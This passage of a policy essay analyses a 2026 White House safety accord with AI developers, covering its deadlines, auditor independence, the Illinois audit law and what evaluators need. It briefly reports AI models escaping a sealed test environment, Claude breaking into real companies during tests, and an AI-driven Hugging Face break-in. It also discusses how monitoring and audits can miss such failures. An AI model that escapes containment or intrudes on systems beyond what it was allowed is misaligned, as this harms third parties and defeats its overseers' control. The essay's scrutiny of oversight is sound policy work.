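- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor

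Only the clause about hacking requires a specific outcome. It has no qualifier such as "reasonably", and no company knows how to guarantee that outcome for an agent that uses the internet. The other layers put people in place to monitor and check.

The auditor has to check whether the controls work "as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. This makes it easier for a company to pass if it intends its controls to do little. Such an audit could have caught Anthropic's mistake that summer, because the company meant its test machines to be offline and they were not. It would have been less likely to catch the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of their sealed environment, because nobody knew about it.

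The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends.

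### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement, which names SpaceX, the owner of xAI, as the sixth company.

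| Deadline | Commitment | What would be enough to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Appointing the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | A written standard, perhaps with evidence that staff follow it |
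| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check whether the company is keeping its commitments | A meeting, or an attempt to arrange one |

A company could meet all five without showing anyone that a safeguard works, partly because the first deadline came four weeks after the meeting, which was long enough to sign a contract but not to rebuild a data centre. Early deadlines for teams and plans would make sense if later ones required results, but Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive no report for two years, and still have kept its promise.

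The order of the deadlines could also cause trouble, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to apply. An experienced auditor can help by telling the company whether a draft rule is clear enough to test. But the auditor may then end up writing the rules and later have to judge its own work.

### What a technical roadmap might add

The roadmap is the commitment most likely to lead to secure design, because a plan for technical controls could include limits that work even when a person or a model makes a mistake. The other commitments create teams, contracts and meetings.

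An audit's usefulness depends on how specifically the companies word their commitments. "We will strengthen the isolation of our test environments during 2027" commits a company to almost nothing. A more useful entry would be "From 1 April, no cybersecurity test will start until a program has tried to reach the internet from the test machine and failed". An auditor could read the program, look at its records, and connect a test machine to the internet to see whether the test still starts. For model weights, a company could promise that by a certain date it will split the decryption key between two people, or cap outgoing data from the machines that hold its unreleased models.

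Companies have some reason to be vague, because a detailed plan shows attackers which defences don't exist yet and a missed date is embarrassing. They could give the full plan to the auditor and the board committee, and publish a shorter version that names each control, its date and the attackers it should stop.

Anthropic's existing roadmap shows that a company can set specific public goals, though Anthropic grades itself on them. The accord would improve on this if an outside auditor checked each goal when it came due. The December commitments require a roadmap and an auditor, but they don't require the auditor to check progress on the roadmap.

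### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Schellman is also one of the firms that collect evidence for certificates under AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, and Desai praises the new product that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 reports. Her remedies therefore deserve some suspicion, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord's single sentence about auditors.

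She gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, which the firm had helped to design. The firm agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favourable report.

Suppose the firm helped build a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons, and the developer now hires the firm to test only that classifier. The firm sends several thousand harmful requests and the classifier stops them all. But the people who designed it probably try the attacks they had in mind when they built it, so they are likely to miss any attack they overlooked then. If they find a flaw, they have to report their own mistake to a paying customer.

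The narrow scope is a separate problem because it misleads customers. A hospital choosing an AI supplier reads that an independent firm has assessed the developer's safety controls, and wrongly assumes that the firm checked whether the developer's agents can break into other systems. An audit rule needs to require both a different firm and a plain statement of scope on the first page. Changing the firm would remove the conflict of interest, but the hospital would still need the statement to know what was assessed.

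Such conflicts will be hard to avoid, because few organisations know how to test the most capable models and many of them already work for the developers. Irregular, for instance, built the tests in which Claude broke into real companies. If Anthropic hired it under the accord to assess how well those tests are isolated, the company would be reviewing a failure that arose from a misunderstanding it was part of. Anthropic asked METR to investigate instead.

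Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. The review matters most, because the accountants who signed reports for Delve's clients already had a professional duty to be independent, so defining independence would not have helped on its own. She also notes that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while auditors know how to examine governance and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to judge a whole AI system. A company might therefore need to hire both.

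The AI industry may get to write the missing definition itself. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The payment card industry's council approves scanning vendors, but several approved vendors certified a shop full of planted flaws.

An AI body could adapt that experiment to test auditors before approving them. It could build a mock test environment, leave one machine connected to the internet, switch off one monitor, delete a week of logs, and see which faults each applicant reported. A firm that missed the internet connection should not certify that a developer's agents can't get out of their test environment.

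### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. In July 2026, its governor signed the first law in any US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

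Yearly audits are an advantage over the accord, under which one assessment might be enough, but a year is a long gap in this industry. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so an auditor who tested one model in January could find several newer ones on sale a year later. An audit of longer-lasting arrangements, such as how the company isolates its tests or who can access the weights, would go out of date more slowly than an audit of a particular model.

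The other differences are in who may do the audit, what they compare the company with, and how much the public can read. The accord leaves all three to the companies. If a legal audit only compares a developer with its own safety framework, it has the same weakness as the California and New York laws, which give developers a reason to make vague promises. Publication matters because a customer who knows only that an audit took place is in the same position as a bank that had only Heartland's certificate.

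The accord could help developers prepare for Illinois audits. If a developer hires an auditor now, it has about a year to find out which of its records are missing before an Illinois audit can reveal the gaps.

### What an evaluator needs to see

The first layer of the accord covers training as well as release, so an evaluator who can use only the finished product can't assess that layer. The evaluator also needs access to earlier versions, models the company uses only internally, the settings of the test machines, and the records of the monitoring systems.

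Those records have to include what staff did about each alert. Target's security system raised urgent alarms that nobody acted on, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments. If staff dismissed several thousand alerts in a year and 5% of those were real, an auditor who reread 20 at random would have a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of seeing no mistakes. Rereading 60 would reduce that chance to about 5%. The accord lets the company and its auditor choose the sample size.

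Some of the most important evidence may exist only in emails and conversations. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator who tested the models without speaking to staff would not have known about these concerns.

Evaluators therefore need employees who feel free to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether employees do. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about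 safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

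The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something that company policy protects, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more eagerly against people who annoy it. The public accounts don't show which of these happened, if either. Whoever was right, a researcher who is unsure what may be said to METR and has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs has good reason to say less.

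A written agreement could protect both sides. Before an assessment starts, the company and the evaluator could list what staff may share, name someone to decide doubtful cases within a day or two, and agree that employees may speak to the evaluator without a manager present. The evaluator would keep trade secrets and unfixed flaws confidential. It could run its tests on the company's machines, so it would not need its own copy of the weights, which could be stolen.

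The evaluator must also be able to report bad news. Desai describes an evaluator that finds a serious security flaw in a model, and a developer that then disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. The board committee could help if the evaluator reports to it directly. If the safety team edits the report first, the committee may never learn of the disagreement. The accord says the committee should receive reports from the external auditors.

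### The case for starting with procedure

Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the accord was "a start", and there are decent arguments for starting this way. Any large company can already name a responsible team and keep records, but nobody can yet write a complete technical standard for safe AI models. If companies waited for that standard, nobody would collect the evidence needed to write it.

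Regulators can also use the records. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the tests promised in the 2023 commitments would produce extensive documentation, which could help the Federal Trade Commission act against deceptive or unfair practices. A voluntary promise may have some legal force, because a company that falsely tells the public it has independent audits may be deceiving its customers.

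Audit reports may matter even more in private lawsuits. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that it is not a sufficient defence to say the AI acted on its own. A court in such a case may want to know what the company knew beforehand. If an auditor had warned the board in March that test machines could reach the internet, the company would struggle to call a break-in in July unforeseeable. This gives directors a strong reason to act on an auditor's findings.

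It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer an auditor who finds little. They can get such an audit without appearing improper by agreeing to a narrow scope or asking to hear the worst findings by telephone rather than in writing. A required minimum scope that covers every risk the accord names would make this harder.

Procedures have led to stricter rules before, as when the Department of Defense moved many contractors from self-attestation to outside assessment. That worked because the department, as the customer, could withhold contracts. Mitch and colleagues list several things a security regime needs, including clear requirements and penalties, and the accord has neither of these.

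The history of AI commitments is less encouraging. AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) reproduced a report that some of the first White House promises called for third-party oversight but didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* warned at the time that the process could become "a narrow compliance exercise". The 2026 accord again asks for outside scrutiny without saying who should provide it, though the companies now have dates by which to hire someone.

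A federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, Duball reports, and Congress is at an impasse.
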